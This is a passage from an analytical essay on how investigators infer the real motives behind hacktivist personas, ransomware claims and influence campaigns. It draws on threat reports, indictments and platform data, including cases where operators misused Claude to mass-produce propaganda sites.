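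If the allegations are right, NoName057(16) is a front that contains hacktivists. A volunteer in another country may believe in the cause, want the cryptocurrency, or enjoy climbing the ranking, and may know nothing of the organisation behind the software. Whether the group is "genuine" therefore has a different answer for its managers than for its members. The volunteers' sincerity hardly matters to a victim, because the managers choose the targets, but it matters more to a prosecutor deciding what to charge a volunteer with.

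### Predatory Sparrow

Iran's opponents also pose as hacktivists. Predatory Sparrow, which calls itself a hacktivist group opposed to Iran's government, claimed the October 2021 attack that stopped petrol pumps across the country. SentinelOne considers the group inauthentic. Its attacks used a slightly altered version of a wiper that another group, Indra, had used, and neither group had any history. Predatory Sparrow also had two accounts, perhaps because its operators had lost the password to the first or someone had hijacked the name.

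The shared malware links the personas to each other but not to a government, and SentinelOne names no sponsor. Press reports widely link Predatory Sparrow to Israel, which has not acknowledged it. In 2021 The New York Times reported that two anonymous American defence officials had attributed the petrol attack to Israel. The rest of the public case is mostly an argument from who benefits, and that kind of reasoning led to the wrong conclusion about Anonymous Sudan.

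In June 2025 Predatory Sparrow took about $90 million in cryptocurrency from the Iranian exchange Nobitex and sent it to addresses from which nobody can recover it. Ordinary thieves would almost certainly have kept the money, but giving it up, like refusing the ransom in the invented energy-company example, does little to show whether the attackers were activists or a state.

### Anonymous Sudan

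Anonymous Sudan appeared in January 2023 and launched denial-of-service attacks on Swedish, Danish and Dutch organisations, supposedly to punish the burning of a Qur'an in Stockholm. It took its name from a 2019 campaign by the loose hacker collective Anonymous, but a prominent Anonymous account disowned the group. In February it joined Killnet, a collective of pro-Russian groups, and the Swedish security company Truesec reported that Anonymous Sudan was a Russian front. After the group disrupted Microsoft's services in June, Truesec's Mattias Wåhlén told Fortune (2023) that it was "a Russian information operation" meant to present Russia as a friend of Muslims.

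CyberCX studied the group's attacks on at least 24 Australian organisations and found more reasons for doubt:

- The group wrote mostly in English and Russian. It first posted in Arabic more than a month after its creation, when researchers had already begun to question its story.
- It had appeared three days before the Stockholm burning, which the press had linked to a former contributor to the Kremlin-backed outlet RT.
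- It kept regular hours and named its targets only as it attacked them, whereas most activists plan in semi-public chats.
- It paid for much of its equipment. Paid proxies, which are rented computers that pass on traffic and hide where it comes from, carried at least a third of the attack traffic. CyberCX estimated their cost at AU$4,000 a month or more and thought the whole operation had plausibly cost tens of thousands of dollars.

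CyberCX was more cautious than Truesec. It had high confidence only that the group was "unlikely" to be authentic and "unlikely" to have a geographical link to Sudan. On its published scale, "unlikely" means a probability of 20–40%. Taken literally, the report left up to a 40% chance that the group did have such a link, which is more than the words "high confidence" suggest. CyberCX saw "a real chance", or 40–55%, of a link with the Russian state.

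In October 2024 US prosecutors unsealed charges against Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer, 22, and his brother Alaa Salah Yusuuf Omer, 27. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that, according to the FBI's complaint, the two led the group from Sudan, and its famous attacks were in effect advertisements for a paid attack service. Customers could buy attacks for $150 a day or $700 a week, or have a country's internet providers knocked offline for $500 an hour. Cloudflare's *Inside LameDuck* (2024), named after the company's label for the group, reports more than 100 users of the service and 35,000 attacks in a year. The group also demanded money from victims: $30,000 from a fan-fiction site, $1 million from Microsoft and as much as $3 million from Scandinavian Airlines.

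### The clues that misled

The group's spending misled analysts most. CyberCX called paid infrastructure "highly suspect" for any ideological group, especially one from a poor country. It gave Sudan's average income as $460 a year, but the web address it cites has the country code of South Sudan, a separate state. Even the right figure would have been a poor guide, because a national average doesn't show whether these particular people had money coming in. At the prices in the complaint, one customer paying by the week would have covered CyberCX's estimate of what the proxies cost.

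CyberCX noted that the group sometimes tried to make money and was promoting Skynet, an attack service costing up to $14,000 a month. It treated Skynet's prices as a guide to what the group might be spending. Prosecutors say that Skynet was the brothers' own product, which would make its prices a guide to their possible income instead.

The way the attacks were organised also fitted a group run by two brothers better than analysts realised. CyberCX correctly judged that Anonymous Sudan was an individual or a small, coordinated group, but took this as a sign of inauthenticity because it compared the group only with large activist collectives, which do behave differently. Two brothers can keep regular hours and plan attacks without telling anyone else. The hours also did not show whether the attackers were in Sudan or Russia, because Khartoum is only an hour behind Moscow. CrowdStrike, which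 helped the investigation, found it "remarkable" that two people had needed so little time and money.

Analysts also counted the group's Russian connection as several pieces of evidence. The group posted in Russian, praised Russia, exchanged publicity with Killnet and attacked countries that Russia dislikes. All four could follow from a single decision to join a popular pro-Russian collective, so counting them separately is the same error as counting the downloader and its certificate separately in the Chaos case.

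The group's spokesman had explained the alliance by telling a Bloomberg reporter that Russia had stood with Sudan and that the Russian hackers "helped us greatly", according to Insurance Journal. Analysts had reason to distrust him, but a real ally would have said the same thing. Suspicion had also become hard to dispel by then, because the lack of Arabic counted against the group, and when Arabic posts appeared, their lateness did too.

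Wrongly calling Anonymous Sudan a state operation may even have helped it, because a reputation for Russian military-grade power does little harm to a business that sells disruption. CyberCX observed that the group followed and shared press coverage of itself.

### What the charges leave open

CrowdStrike called the indictment "strong evidence" against the theory that the group was a government front. Cloudflare, which also helped the investigation, warned that charges against two Sudanese leaders do not rule out Russian involvement, and pointed to attacks on Ukrainian state bodies and on transport in the Baltic countries. The FBI's affidavit also said that the group shared ideas with Killnet and sometimes appeared to act with it. Such cooperation is consistent with Russian direction but does not establish it.

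People who think the brothers were responsible also disagree about the motive. In the complaint, the FBI treated the famous attacks as advertising. Martin Estrada, the US attorney who announced the charges, said that the group held a "Sudanese nationalist ideology" and chose its targets accordingly. CrowdStrike thinks the brothers mainly wanted notoriety. The younger brother allegedly attacked Israel's rocket-warning apps on 7 October 2023, as rockets were falling. Hatred would explain that better than marketing, though the attack did bring attention. A mixed motive seems most likely, and a group that sells attacks can still mean some of its political statements.

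Prosecutors say the brothers have been in custody since March 2024 but would not say where. When prosecutors announced the charges that October, neither man had been extradited or tried, so the account of who ran the group was still an accusation. CrowdStrike saw no activity after the arrests, but Cloudflare dates a claimed attack on a Bahraini internet provider to May 2024. If that date is right, someone else could still use the group's name by then.

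### Comparing the clues

The table uses prosecutors' allegations and companies' assessments as well as established facts.

| Clue | Handala | Cyber Army of Russia Reborn | NoName057(16) | Predatory Sparrow | Anonymous Sudan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Wipers, long access to networks | Attack services paid for by the GRU | Custom software, volunteers' computers | Custom wiper | Rented servers and proxies |
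| Language | Pro-Palestinian, later openly pro-Iranian | Pro-Russian | Pro-Russian | Against Iran's government | English and Russian, later Arabic |
| Targets | Israel, Iranian dissidents, then the US | Ukraine, Western water systems | States that support Ukraine | Iranian fuel supply and finance | Very varied, from Sweden to Kenya |
| Timing | Began during the Gaza war, surged in the Iran war | Leaks within a day of GRU attacks | Began after the invasion of Ukraine | Attacks during Israel's conflict with Iran | Began days before the Qur'an burning |
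| Alliances | Homeland Justice and Karma, apparently the same operators | Other pro-Russian groups | Cyber Army of Russia Reborn | Indra, apparently the same operators | Killnet and others |
| Income | No significant income known | State funds | State backing, with payments to volunteers | None known; destroyed $90 million | Sold attacks, extorted victims |
| Shared infrastructure | Leak sites of older Iranian personas | GRU attack plan in its channel | Software from a state-created body | Malware shared with Indra | None with a state made public |

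Language, targets and alliances did little to distinguish genuine groups from fronts. Anonymous Sudan's messages and alliances were much like those a Russian front might have chosen, and anyone with a Telegram account can imitate them. Timing helped only when it depended on secret knowledge. Any group can attack after an event in the news, but publishing stolen files within a day of a GRU break-in requires help from someone who knew about the break-in.

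A group's resources pointed to government backing when money alone could not buy them. Anonymous Sudan rented its servers, whereas the operators behind Homeland Justice spent over a year inside a government's network. Shared infrastructure was the most useful evidence for distinguishing Handala from Anonymous Sudan, because investigators could connect Handala to operations that served Iran before the Palestinian persona existed. They found no similar connection for Anonymous Sudan, but this was weaker evidence that the group was independent, since a careful sponsor would have avoided leaving one.

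The group's income would have been the most useful clue to pursue earlier. A group with expensive equipment and no visible customers needs a sponsor, while one that sells attacks at advertised prices may not. But selling attacks does not rule out state involvement, as the Treasury's claims about ministry hackers seeking money for themselves suggest.

A newer persona, MrHex, shows how these clues can conflict. DomainTools' *MrHex* (2026) reports that the people behind it moved from selling stolen data to publishing political leaks on Iran's behalf, used hosting in Iran and called Handala their "brothers". On 30 September 2026 one of them claimed that Handala had supplied files on Israeli and American targets, and some of this material later appeared on MrHex's sites. DomainTools thinks Handala may have provided it. But MrHex's history of selling data resembles Anonymous Sudan's business, and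 anyone can claim a famous ally. The files are better evidence of a link to Handala if MrHex had them before anyone published them, because a criminal seeking attention could have copied them afterwards.

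## How often is a claimed motive false?

Nobody knows how often a claimed motive is false, because no public dataset records both the motive attackers claimed and their real one. Estimating the rate would require a representative set of attacks, the reason the attackers gave for each, and independent evidence of the real reason. In the big annual reports on cyberattacks, an analyst records one motive per case. If a spy's fake ransom note fools the analyst, the case is recorded as crime, and otherwise as espionage, but neither entry records that the attacker lied. Exposed false flags can't be used to estimate the rate either, because they leave out the successful ones.

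The European Repository of Cyber Incidents, a database run by a group of European research institutes, comes nearest to answering this question. Its coders note the basis of each attribution, such as whether a government, a security company or the attackers themselves named the culprit. Users can therefore see which attributions rely on the attackers' own claims, but not whether the attackers told the truth about their motives.

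### What the annual reports count

Four reports give figures for roughly the same year, 2025: Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026); Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026); the yearly survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026); and CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, which covers the EU's own institutions. Verizon's percentages in the table come from *Verizon DBIR 2026*, a summary by the security company Positive Technologies.

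| Report | What it counts | Money | Espionage | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Data breaches worldwide | 88% | 13% | Leaves out breaches with no known motive |
| Mandiant | Groups its investigators met | 41% | 16% | 37% unknown, 6% notoriety or other |
| ENISA | Incidents affecting the EU | 29.3% | 5.9% | 57.3% ideology, 7.5% everything else |
| CERT-EU | Activity against EU institutions | 30% | 38%, including quiet access kept for later use | 32% |

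Most of the disagreement comes from what each organisation counts. Verizon counts breaches, meaning incidents in which data was confirmed to have reached an outsider. Its figures leave out most hacktivism, which consists mainly of denial-of-service attacks that usually take no data. ENISA includes denial-of-service attacks, and they make up 51.3% of its incidents. Mandiant counts groups, so a gang with fifty victims counts the same as a spy unit with one.

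The people who assign the motives also differ. Verizon combines its own investigations with records from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurance brokers. Some contributors use the VERIS vocabulary directly, and Verizon converts the records of others. An automated step then fills in missing entries. If that step, or an insurance clerk, entered "Financial" for every ransom note, a spy's fake note would count as financially motivated crime without anyone having considered whether the motive was real.

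Mandiant's analysts sort the traces of each intrusion into clusters and judge each cluster's goal. They don't always know whether two clusters come from the same people. In one 2025 campaign, callers tricked employees into giving them access to company data, and the victims later received extortion demands. Because so much time passed between the thefts and the demands, the analysts track the thieves and the extortionists separately.

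ENISA takes its 8,257 incidents mainly from open sources, with some anonymised reports from member states and partners (Pogorelec, 2026, *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target*). Open sources include announcements that hacktivists and ransomware gangs post, so the attackers supply part of the evidence.

### The cases with no known motive

Mandiant lists the motive of 37% of groups as unknown, which is enough to change which motive is most common. The financial share would rise from 41% to 78% if all of these groups were after money, and the espionage share would rise from 16% to 53% if all of them were spying.

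Verizon treats "unknown" as "unmeasured" and drops those cases from its percentages. It reports who the attacker was for 22,345 breaches but a motive for only 18,175. Some of the other 4,170 were accidents, which have no motive. Errors caused 8% of breaches, or about 1,800, so perhaps 2,400 deliberate breaches, roughly one in nine, have no recorded motive.

A well-disguised attack will not be recorded as having an unknown motive, because the disguise gives the analyst a motive to record. The unknown cases are more likely to be intrusions that defenders stopped before the attackers did anything revealing. Mandiant saw attackers try to make money in only 30% of its 2025 investigations, but some attackers in the other 70% may have wanted to and been removed before they could try.

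The trends are no more reliable than the totals. The share of espionage groups in Mandiant's cases rose from 8% to 16% between 2024 and 2025, while espionage fell from 17% to 13% of Verizon's breaches over nearly the same period. The 17% had itself been a jump, which Verizon attributed mainly to public cases of espionage, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. CERT-EU attributes cybercrime's growing share to both its own wider monitoring and a real increase.

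### When state hackers want money

ASIS International also reports how Verizon's 2025 edition classified the motives of state-sponsored attackers. Espionage was a motive in 74% of their incidents, money in 28%, and a "secondary" motive, meaning that they attacked the victim to reach another target, in 26%. An incident can have several motives, and since 74% and 28% add up to 102%, at least 2% must have involved both espionage and money.

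Some governments do want the money, so the 28% is not the share of state operations that pose as crime. Mandiant's financial category includes six North Korean groups that earn money for their government, and Verizon's review of the year puts North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts at a record $2.02 billion. North Korean IT workers also take remote jobs under false or stolen identities and send their pay home. They lie about who they are and who gets the salary, but they do want the salary. In Mandiant's cases these workers went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, the same as spies, so an employer can't tell which of the two it has found from how long the intruder went unnoticed.

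Other state hackers moonlight, using their employer's tools or access to make money for themselves. The US Treasury made this allegation in August 2026 when it sanctioned hackers linked to the Mabna Institute in Tehran. A moonlighter's ransom note is sincere because its writer wants to be paid, but an investigator who recognises the tools may wrongly conclude that a government ordered the attack.

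One unresolved case is an attack on a South Asian software company that Symantec described in February 2025. The attacker used the RA World ransomware along with tools previously seen only in espionage linked to China, and asked for $2 million, or $1 million if paid within three days. Symantec thought the attacker was most likely one person using an employer's tools to earn money on the side. The company had no obvious value to a spy, and the attacker made an effort to negotiate, which a spy posing as a criminal would have had less reason to do. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, though, and someone could also have sold or leaked the tools.

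SentinelOne and Recorded Future reached no firm conclusion about why an earlier group, ChamelGang, used ransomware. They suspect the group of spying for China and linked it to ransomware attacks in 2022 on the office of Brazil's president and a large public hospital in India, both of which would interest a spy. The files on the victims' computers were consistent with four motives: making money, causing disruption, providing cover and destroying evidence.

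Palmer reports NCC Group's view that state-backed operations from China, Russia and North Korea have all used ransomware services as a front. Palmer gives no number of cases, so the article doesn't show how often this happens.

Verizon's figures give a rough upper limit on the share of outside attacks in which investigators noticed a disguise but still coded the motive as financial. State-affiliated attackers made up about 15% of outside attackers in the 2025 edition, and 28% of their incidents were coded as financial, which gives a limit of about 4%. The true share must be lower, because North Korea's thefts really are for money. The limit is only rough because the 28% refers to incidents and the 15% to breaches. It also leaves out spies whom investigators mistook for criminals, who matter most here.

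### Lies about success

Attackers also lie about what they have achieved, which is a separate question from whether they lie about their motives. A hacktivist who sincerely supports Russia may falsely boast of having shut down a bank, and a spy posing as a criminal may have stolen exactly the files the ransom note describes.

The best figures on hacktivists' boasts come from the 2025 edition of ENISA's Threat Landscape. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA*, denial-of-service attacks made up 77% of incidents, but only 2% of them disrupted a service. The 2026 edition gives the same impression. Hinton (2026), in *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026 Separates Volume From Impact*, quotes its finding that ideology-driven claims "did not result in large-scale or significant impact". Hinton also notes that operators of essential services call these attacks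 "noise".

Most of the other 98% of attacks probably happened but failed, or slowed a website for a few minutes. But counting announcements gives the groups that make the most claims the most influence on the totals. NoName057(16) made over 60% of the claims in the 2025 edition, and hacktivists accounted for 79% of all incidents. If the group's share of hacktivist incidents was similar, it carried out nearly half of the incidents ENISA counted that year. Whether those incidents should be classified as ideological or as state activity therefore depends largely on whether US prosecutors are right that the Russian state is behind the group.

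Ransomware gangs invent victims as well, though nobody has published a reliable rate. In June 2024 the LockBit gang claimed to have stolen data from the US Federal Reserve, but the files it released came from the much smaller Evolve Bank & Trust. Check Point Research found that another gang, FunkSec, had padded its leak site with data from old hacktivist leaks.

Leak sites undercount victims too, because gangs normally list the companies that refuse to pay. Verizon found that 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay, so the other 31% or so would mostly not appear. Exaggerated claims and missing victims don't reliably cancel out. Qilin had the most leak-site entries of any gang in 2025, but Akira turned up in 15% of Mandiant's ransomware cases and Qilin in only 5%. Mandiant's clients are not typical victims, so this does not prove that Qilin was exaggerating, but it shows that a ranking based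 on gangs' claims can differ from one based on investigations.

When a group invents a victim, the invention is weak evidence of its motive. A gang that wants money gains from looking busy, because frightened victims pay and criminal partners prefer a successful brand. A government front also gains from looking dangerous, but for different reasons.

### What miscoding does to the totals

Suppose analysts code 80% of incidents as financial. Suppose also that 20% of the non-financial incidents are disguised well enough to be among them, and that analysts put 2% of the truly financial incidents in some other category. All three rates are invented. Let C be the coded financial share, F the true one, a the share of non-financial incidents coded as financial, and b the share of financial incidents coded as something else. Then:

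C = F × (1 − b) + (1 − F) × a

Solving for the true share gives:

F = (C − a) / (1 − a − b) = (0.80 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.02) = 0.60 / 0.78 ≈ 77%

Out of 1,000 incidents, 769 are truly financial, and analysts code 754 of them correctly. They also code 46 disguised incidents as financial, for a total of 800. The other motives therefore account for about 23% of incidents, while the coded figure is 20%.

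The size of the correction depends on how common disguise is. The table keeps the other two rates fixed.

| Non-financial incidents disguised as financial | True share of other motives | "Financial" incidents that are really something else |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 0% |
| 5% | 19% | 1% |
| 20% | 23% | 6% |
| 50% | 38% | 23% |

If no attackers disguised their motives, the true share of non-financial motives would be below the coded 20%, because the only errors would be financial incidents put in the wrong category. If one in five spies and activists successfully posed as criminals, only 6% of apparent criminals would be impostors, because real criminals are so numerous. A company that believed every ransom note would therefore usually be right, but an intelligence agency that relied on the same statistics would miss a fifth of the operations it is looking for.

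The formula assumes one motive per incident, so it can't handle a moonlighter or a government that also wants the ransom. It also needs a value for *a*, which no dataset supplies.

### Whose claims deserve more trust

Established ransomware gangs are the most believable, at least about wanting money. They are common, since organised criminals make up 87% of the outside attackers in Verizon's breach data. About three in ten victims pay, and the median payment was $139,875. Years of collecting payments are stronger evidence of a gang's motive than a single ransom note. However, a spy can still pose as an established gang, as Rapid7 believes MuddyWater did with Chaos.

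How likely a claimed motive is to be false depends on the victim as well as the brand. Pogorelec reports that in European public administration, ransomware claims mainly involve municipalities, while state-linked groups target ministries and diplomatic organisations. A ransom note is therefore more likely to state the real motive at a town hall than at a foreign ministry.

Long-running hacktivist groups' claims about which side they support are fairly reliable, because their choice of targets over months is hard to explain by any other loyalty. Their claims to be independent are much less reliable, and ENISA's figures give good reason to doubt their claims to have shut something down.

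A persona with no history deserves the least trust, whatever motive it claims, because it has no record of payments or targets to check and its operators have no reputation to lose. Many spies claim no motive, so a rate of false claims would not cover them. Some of these spies are probably among the 37% of groups whose goal Mandiant could not determine.

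## Are influence campaigns run for politics or for money?

Operators of influence campaigns seldom announce a motive, so people infer one from the content. Political content is weak evidence of a political motive, because political posts draw readers, and anyone who draws readers can sell advertising to them. An account that praises a candidate every day may belong to someone who wants that candidate to win, or to someone who wants the advertising revenue.

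Some influence campaigns in the 2016 US election were run for money and others for politics. Teenagers in Macedonia made money from online groups and pages for Trump supporters, according to an NPR report carried by The Public's Radio. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose staff posed as Americans, took both sides in American disputes. US prosecutors alleged in 2018 that it had promoted a New York rally for Trump and another against him on the same day in November 2016, and that its aim was to sow discord. Someone who saw only the posts would probably have thought the Macedonians were the committed partisans.

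### The writer, the contractor and the client

Influence for hire, in which a company runs an influence operation for paying clients, involves at least three sets of motives. Suppose a mining company pays an agency €50,000 for favourable coverage of a government that is about to award a mining licence, and the agency pays a student €10 per article. The student wants the €10, the agency wants its fee, and the mining company wants the licence. Every article praises the country's president, although nobody involved cares who governs. If the president's party were the client instead, the articles could be identical, and the student and the agency would have the same motives.

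An employer can also require political opinions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator who ran propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic. The operator had Anthropic's AI model, Claude, draft employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operator then scored employees' articles, partly on their politics, and asked Claude which employees to dismiss. The articles are therefore good evidence of what the employer rewarded, but not of what the journalists believed.

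### The French advertising agency

Anthropic traced another operation, which it calls GTG-54002, to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The operator used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, credited to made-up journalists. Each site had a matching account on X. More than 250 other fake accounts, most of them created in June and July 2025, commented on the stories and spread them. The sites looked like independent local newsrooms, but the operator had registered their domains from France within ten weeks and hosted them all together, which allowed Anthropic to connect them to a single Claude account.

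The network often took a real news story and rewrote it in opposite political directions for different audiences. It also added political angles to stories that had none and moved stories to unrelated countries without their original context. Its main targets were the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic concluded that the agency had no political agenda of its own and changed sides depending on who was paying.

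The evidence that the agency was indifferent to politics is stronger than the evidence that somebody was paying for each article. Anthropic could not confirm any client. The agency may have been building up the sites for later use. Its instructions to Claude required every article to include three or four links to other pages on the same site, and the articles were meant to raise the sites' search rankings. A site that ranks well can earn advertising income or give the agency something to sell to future clients.

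The coverage of Congo is the best evidence of a client. It amounted to only 318 articles, less than 4% of the total. Unlike the rest, it usually kept to one side, supporting the Congolese government on mineral deals and on its conflict with Rwanda. On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of one another. In the network's first weeks, the vast majority of the fake personas following its X accounts had ties to Congo. Because these followers were fake, they show where somebody put effort but are a poor measure of how many Congolese readers were interested.

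Anthropic saw signs that clients who cared about the outcome of the conflict may have paid for the articles, but it found no evidence that any government directed the work. A mining company, a political party or a wealthy supporter abroad could also have wanted the articles. An X account that presented itself as a Congolese civilian "digital army" followed several of the network's accounts, but this is weak evidence of a connection because anyone can follow an account.

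Few real people read any of this. Anthropic placed the operation in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to rate how far an influence operation has spread. Advertising income depends on readers, while an agency that charges by the article gets paid even if nobody reads its work, so the low readership counts somewhat against advertising as the agency's main source of income. However, Anthropic intervened before the sites had built an audience.

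Some firms do covert political work alongside commercial advertising, and the combination can reveal the contractor's motive. OpenAI (2025) found one operation promoting a supposed news brand, Newstop Africa, while also producing advertisements for Russian companies and unlicensed online gambling. OpenAI judged the mixture consistent with a commercial company doing influence for hire. The gambling advertisements suggest that the contractor took the political work for money, but they don't show why the client wanted it.

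### What X's country labels showed

On 22 November 2025, X began showing on users' profiles the country or region where each account appears to be based. Many accounts that posed as American, on both the left and the right, turned out to be abroad. X placed @American in Pakistan and @MAGANationX, a self-described "Patriot Voice for We The People", in eastern Europe. Gizmodo reported that a self-described "proud democrat" and "professional MAGA hunter" with more than 50,000 followers was based in Kenya. It also found an account devoted to news of Trump's granddaughter Kai in Macedonia, nine years after the teenagers ran their pages there.

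Researchers mostly explained these accounts as attempts to make money. X shared advertising revenue with accounts that attracted a lot of engagement, meaning replies, reposts and other reactions. Renée DiResta, who studies social media at Georgetown University, explains in *On the Internet No One Knows You’re a “MAGA patriot” in Lagos* that a foreigner could invent an American persona, buy a blue checkmark without a meaningful identity check, post a stream of provocations and collect the income. This practice is called engagement farming. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that someone posing as an American influencer can earn more than a Russian or Indian one. 404 Media's *America’s Polarization Has Become the World's Side Hustle* blames the platforms' payment programmes for the whole phenomenon.

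X's revenue-sharing payments cannot explain why most small accounts posted, because those accounts could not have qualified. X required a paid subscription, 500 verified followers and at least five million impressions (times a post appeared on someone's screen) within three months, or about 55,000 a day. An account that fell short must have had another source of income or another reason to post.

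In *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) compared 4,100 accounts that claimed to be in the United States but that X placed abroad with 4,100 that X placed in the United States. All of the profiles signalled an interest in US politics. Before X's location labels appeared, the accounts abroad had posted more scams, more misleading content and more about cryptocurrency. The differences for scams and cryptocurrency were modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the two groups overlapped heavily on both measures.

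The accounts abroad posted about as much left-leaning and right-leaning material as the American ones, so their politics would not have revealed that they were foreign. Their original posts were also less toxic, which seems at odds with the idea that they relied on provoking rage, although a post can provoke anger without insulting anyone. Chuai and colleagues conclude that these accounts look at least as much like cross-border fraud as like foreign political influence.

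After the labels appeared, the accounts abroad posted 13.1% less than they would have if they had followed the trend among the American accounts. The drop was 29.2% for accounts in Africa and 24.4% for those in Asia, with no detectable change in Europe, where an account is more likely to belong to an American who has moved. Accounts that had posted a lot about cryptocurrency or scams cut back more than others, which fits a commercial motive, because a scammer makes less money when people stop believing the persona. A government's operators might also abandon an exposed account, so the drop does not rule out government campaigns.

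Paying subscribers reduced their activity by only 4%, compared with 21.4% among accounts without a subscription. One possible reason is that accounts X paid for engagement lost little by being exposed, since engagement per post did not detectably change. Subscribers may also have included more genuine Americans living abroad.

### Location and motive

A country label can contradict a claimed identity, but it would be the same for a freelancer in Lagos seeking advertising income and one paid by a foreign government. Linvill had long suspected that Iran's government controlled some apparently British accounts that commented on Scottish independence. When he checked one, its label read "Connected via Iran Android App". This was useful evidence because he already had other reasons for suspicion. Laura Loomer, a right-wing influencer close to Trump, made a much broader claim with much less evidence.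 She said that hostility to Jews and to Trump's movement was a Muslim Brotherhood operation, and cited one pro-Trump account labelled as based in Turkey as support.

X's location labels can also be wrong. Three NBC journalists found that X had placed them in countries they had recently visited. Israel's government denounced "fake 'Gazan' accounts", including one with a British app-store label. The account then posted a video of a man among tents, who said he had left Gaza only once, to study in London. People also use virtual private networks (VPNs) to hide their location for privacy, so X adds a warning to some labels.

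Axios reported that X soon withdrew a separate label showing the country where each account was created, because the data were "not 100% for old accounts". Other errors were deliberate. The US Department of Homeland Security denied a false claim that its account was based in Israel, and Fortune (2025) reported that the monitoring company NewsGuard had found forged screenshots that made American accounts look foreign.

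### State contractors and their sponsors

Governments also hire companies to run influence operations. Russia's Social Design Agency is the best-documented example, because journalists obtained its internal files in 2024. It was one of the main organisations behind Doppelgänger, a campaign that began in 2022 and imitated established news sites to weaken support for Ukraine. Laine and Morozova (2024) describe a leaked video, in the style of a film trailer, in which Ilya Gambashidze, who headed the project, sits at a computer in a hoodie reading "Russian Ideological Troops" while captions advertise "300 media outlets, 20 think tanks". The video resembles a sales pitch, though Gambashidze may also have believed in the cause.

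In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) analysed more than 3,000 of the leaked documents and concluded that observers had overestimated the campaign's impact and that the agency had used countermeasures against the campaign to strengthen its position. Thomas Rid, who had doubted that Guccifer 2.0 was a lone hacker, also studied the files. According to Jurecic, Rid and Patja (2024), he titled his article about them "The Lies Russia Tells Itself".

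A contractor can exaggerate its results because its sponsor depends on its reports. An official in Moscow, for example, cannot easily find out whether a campaign changed German opinions about Ukraine. If a Western government denounces the campaign, the contractor can present this as proof that it worked. The contractor may then choose stunts that attract Western attention over quieter work that would serve the state better. This would mislead analysts who infer the state's priorities directly from the contractor's output.

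The same temptation exists when the client is a politician. Anthropic linked a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. The platform ran about a thousand fake X accounts, and its dashboards displayed the likes and views those accounts generated. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. The dashboards showed figures in the millions for another senior official, but Anthropic could not verify them.

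The platform's news site also republished articles from Russian and Chinese state media after removing the attribution. State media are a convenient source of free articles for a commercial firm, but an analyst who saw only the site might have blamed Moscow or Beijing.

Leaked files are better evidence of who gave the orders than of what the work achieved. VSquare reports that later documents from the Social Design Agency describe the planning of a provocation for which a Serbian court convicted three men. The court found that "structures of the intelligence service of the Russian Federation" had directed the men. The link to the agency and to Russia's Presidential Administration comes from the leaked documents.

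### Telling the explanations apart

Investigators can compare an operation's behavior with what they would expect from a political or a financial motive. This table lists tendencies, and a single operation can fit more than one column.

| Test | Engagement farmer | Agency with a client | State's own staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of position | Follows whatever draws readers | Firm on the client's subject, flexible elsewhere | Firm on the state's interests, but may back both sides of a foreign dispute |
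| Advertising | Earns money from it | Lives on fees, and may buy advertising | Buys advertising or does without |
| Timing | Follows popular news | Follows the client's needs | Follows the state's plans |
| When platform payments stop | Leaves or changes subject | Continues while the client pays | Continues |

The consistency of accounts' political positions helps reveal a campaign's motive only when examined across the whole network. Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren found that the Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts had specialised roles, according to *Beyond Content* (2026), a study of the agency's Reddit accounts. One account could therefore appear to support one side consistently while another operator's account argued for the other.

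A campaign that backs both sides may still have a political motive. Alliance4Europe's *From Africa with a Russian Agenda* describes Facebook pages, probably run from Africa, that were active during the first round of France's 2024 snap elections. Four of them targeted far-right voters, one targeted French Muslims and one the African diaspora. The pages supported opposing factions, possibly to divide the French.

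A consistent political position can also be profitable. Anthropic found one person in rural Bangladesh producing invented news for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. The stories always favoured the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024, but Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for the work. A loyal supporter would behave this way, but so would someone earning money from a loyal audience.

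Whether an operator pays for advertising or earns money from it is a useful clue to its motive. The French pages bought political advertisements, and CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) describes how the Social Design Agency spread Doppelgänger through the advertising system of Meta, Facebook's owner. An operator who spends money to reach readers and has nothing to sell them probably has a sponsor.

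Influencers who post for money can still benefit a state. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) studied 204 foreign influencers who post about China on TikTok, and estimated their median income from this work at $400 to $800 a month. Their videos drew more engagement than state media's. An influencer could make flattering videos purely for that income, and China's government would still benefit.

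Timing is weak evidence of motive when an operation merely follows the news, because content farmers and governments both do that. The Congo articles are stronger evidence. Someone seeking advertising income would usually write for a large audience that advertisers pay well to reach, such as Americans, so sustained attention to Congolese mineral deals suggests that somebody had an interest in the deals themselves.

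X may have provided a test of what happens when payment stops. In March 2026 it planned to base creators' pay more on engagement from their home region. One user objected that creators in countries with few X users would struggle to earn anything. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, replied that they could still post about American politics, but "We just won't send money overseas for that content" (Engadget, *X is changing its revenue-sharing policy*, 2026). Elon Musk, X's owner, paused the plan the same day. X then announced that it would end revenue sharing after 7 September and reward original content instead (Moon, *X is replacing revenue sharing with a new original content rewards program*, 2026).

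Accounts claiming to be American that went quiet after September were more likely to have been posting for payments from X than those that continued. But some engagement farmers will qualify for the new rewards, and others earn their money from scams. The posts that Chuai and colleagues collected end in February 2026, before either change, so they cannot show how the accounts responded.

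## Do AI-generated personas make motive harder to infer?

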